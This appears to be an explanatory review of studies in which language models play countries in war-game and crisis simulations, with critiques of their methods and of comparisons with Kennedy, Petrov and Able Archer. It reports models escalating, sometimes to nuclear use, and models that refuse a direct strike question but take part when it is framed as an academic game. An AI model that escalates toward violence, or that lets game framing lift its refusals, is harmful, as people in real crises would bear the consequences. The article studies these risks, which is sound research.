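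Rivera and colleagues ran the study that started much of this debate, using models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end, even when the game began without a crisis.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated the version without a crisis on a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried some simple remedies. One lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Others added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

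| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Request to think about balancing aims and risks | 28% |
| Request to think about de-escalation | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten runs of each version are limited evidence for that. Nuclear actions fell to zero when the model was asked to think about de-escalation, but the reported averages imply only about six across all ten runs of the original version. They also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, and a country that gave in to every demand would score very well on de-escalation.

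Their results are more useful as a warning about comparisons with history. Nobody knows which temperature setting would correspond to Kennedy, or whether a fair prompt would mention de-escalation. If changing the temperature and adding one instruction can roughly halve the score, the model has no single level of aggression to compare with a leader's.

Calling the exercise a game also changes how models respond. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A researcher who counted refusals as restraint would judge Claude very differently from one who looked only at the game.

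### Matching models to crisis data

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, by Rommin Adl and Peyton Williams, is a more systematic attempt to connect simulated behaviour to the historical record. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a five-round dispute over Greenland, with eight possible actions. The results are further evidence that framing affects what models choose. Escalatory actions made up 10.7% of choices in the basic version, 28.6% when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility, and 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future.

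The percentages need recalculating, though. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of their 3,615 game files as mock runs, in which a stand-in program supplied the answers. Their main results cover only the 2,572 English games, and they do not seem to have removed the 317 mock runs among them. At 30 choices per game, the English games contain 77,160 choices. Subtracting the 23 choices excluded for other reasons leaves 77,137, which is exactly the size of their main sample. About 12% of that sample therefore appears to come from the stand-in program rather than from any model.

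Adl and Williams acknowledge that no people played their game, and they use data on past crises as a substitute. The paper only summarises its appendices, so readers who want to check how the eight actions match the historical categories will need the detailed versions, which are in separate files. Even a careful match would leave two problems. Four of the eight actions count as escalation, so a player choosing at random would escalate half the time, and a different menu would change that figure. The crisis data also cover only disputes that had already become crises, so models playing an ordinary dispute would look peaceful by comparison. Adl and Williams suggest that future work give human players the same roles and the same eight actions, which would avoid both problems.

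League and Dawson suggest using history another way, by starting a model in an exact historical situation and changing more and more facts until it stops following the record. They have reason to expect difficulty, because in their Napoleonic war games France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

### People who held back

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst writing for Brookings, thinks an AI trained on the doctrine of the time might have started a war in each of three Cold War crises in which people showed restraint. His first example is President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly identified sunlight reflected from clouds as five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reasoned that a real attack would be far larger and did not recommend retaliation. That November,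 during the NATO exercise Able Archer, the Soviets readied real nuclear weapons because they feared an attack, and the American general Leonard Perroots advised against responding in kind.

O'Hanlon's examples show that individual judgement can matter a great deal, but they are a poor basis for comparing people with machines. He chose crises that ended well and, within each, the person who held back. In the same crises, most of Kennedy's advisers first wanted air strikes, and by the surviving accounts the captain of submarine B-59 called for his nuclear torpedo. O'Hanlon's AI is hypothetical and limited to the doctrine of its day, whereas the training data of today's language models includes accounts of Petrov. Petrov also did not have to reject doctrine, because anyone who knew how a first strike was supposed to work could see that launching only five missiles made no sense.

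O'Hanlon acknowledges that a very good AI might also have shown restraint, perhaps more than some people would. His main recommendation, that no AI should have the power to start a nuclear war, does not depend on how AI compares with people, because even a small risk of error would justify it. He would extend the ban to conventional attacks on nuclear weapons, such as the air strikes that Kennedy's advisers proposed.

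Researchers could test the claim about Petrov by giving a model invented alarms that it could not have read about. Some would need to be false and some real, because a model that always waited would get every false alarm right without being able to tell false alarms from real ones.
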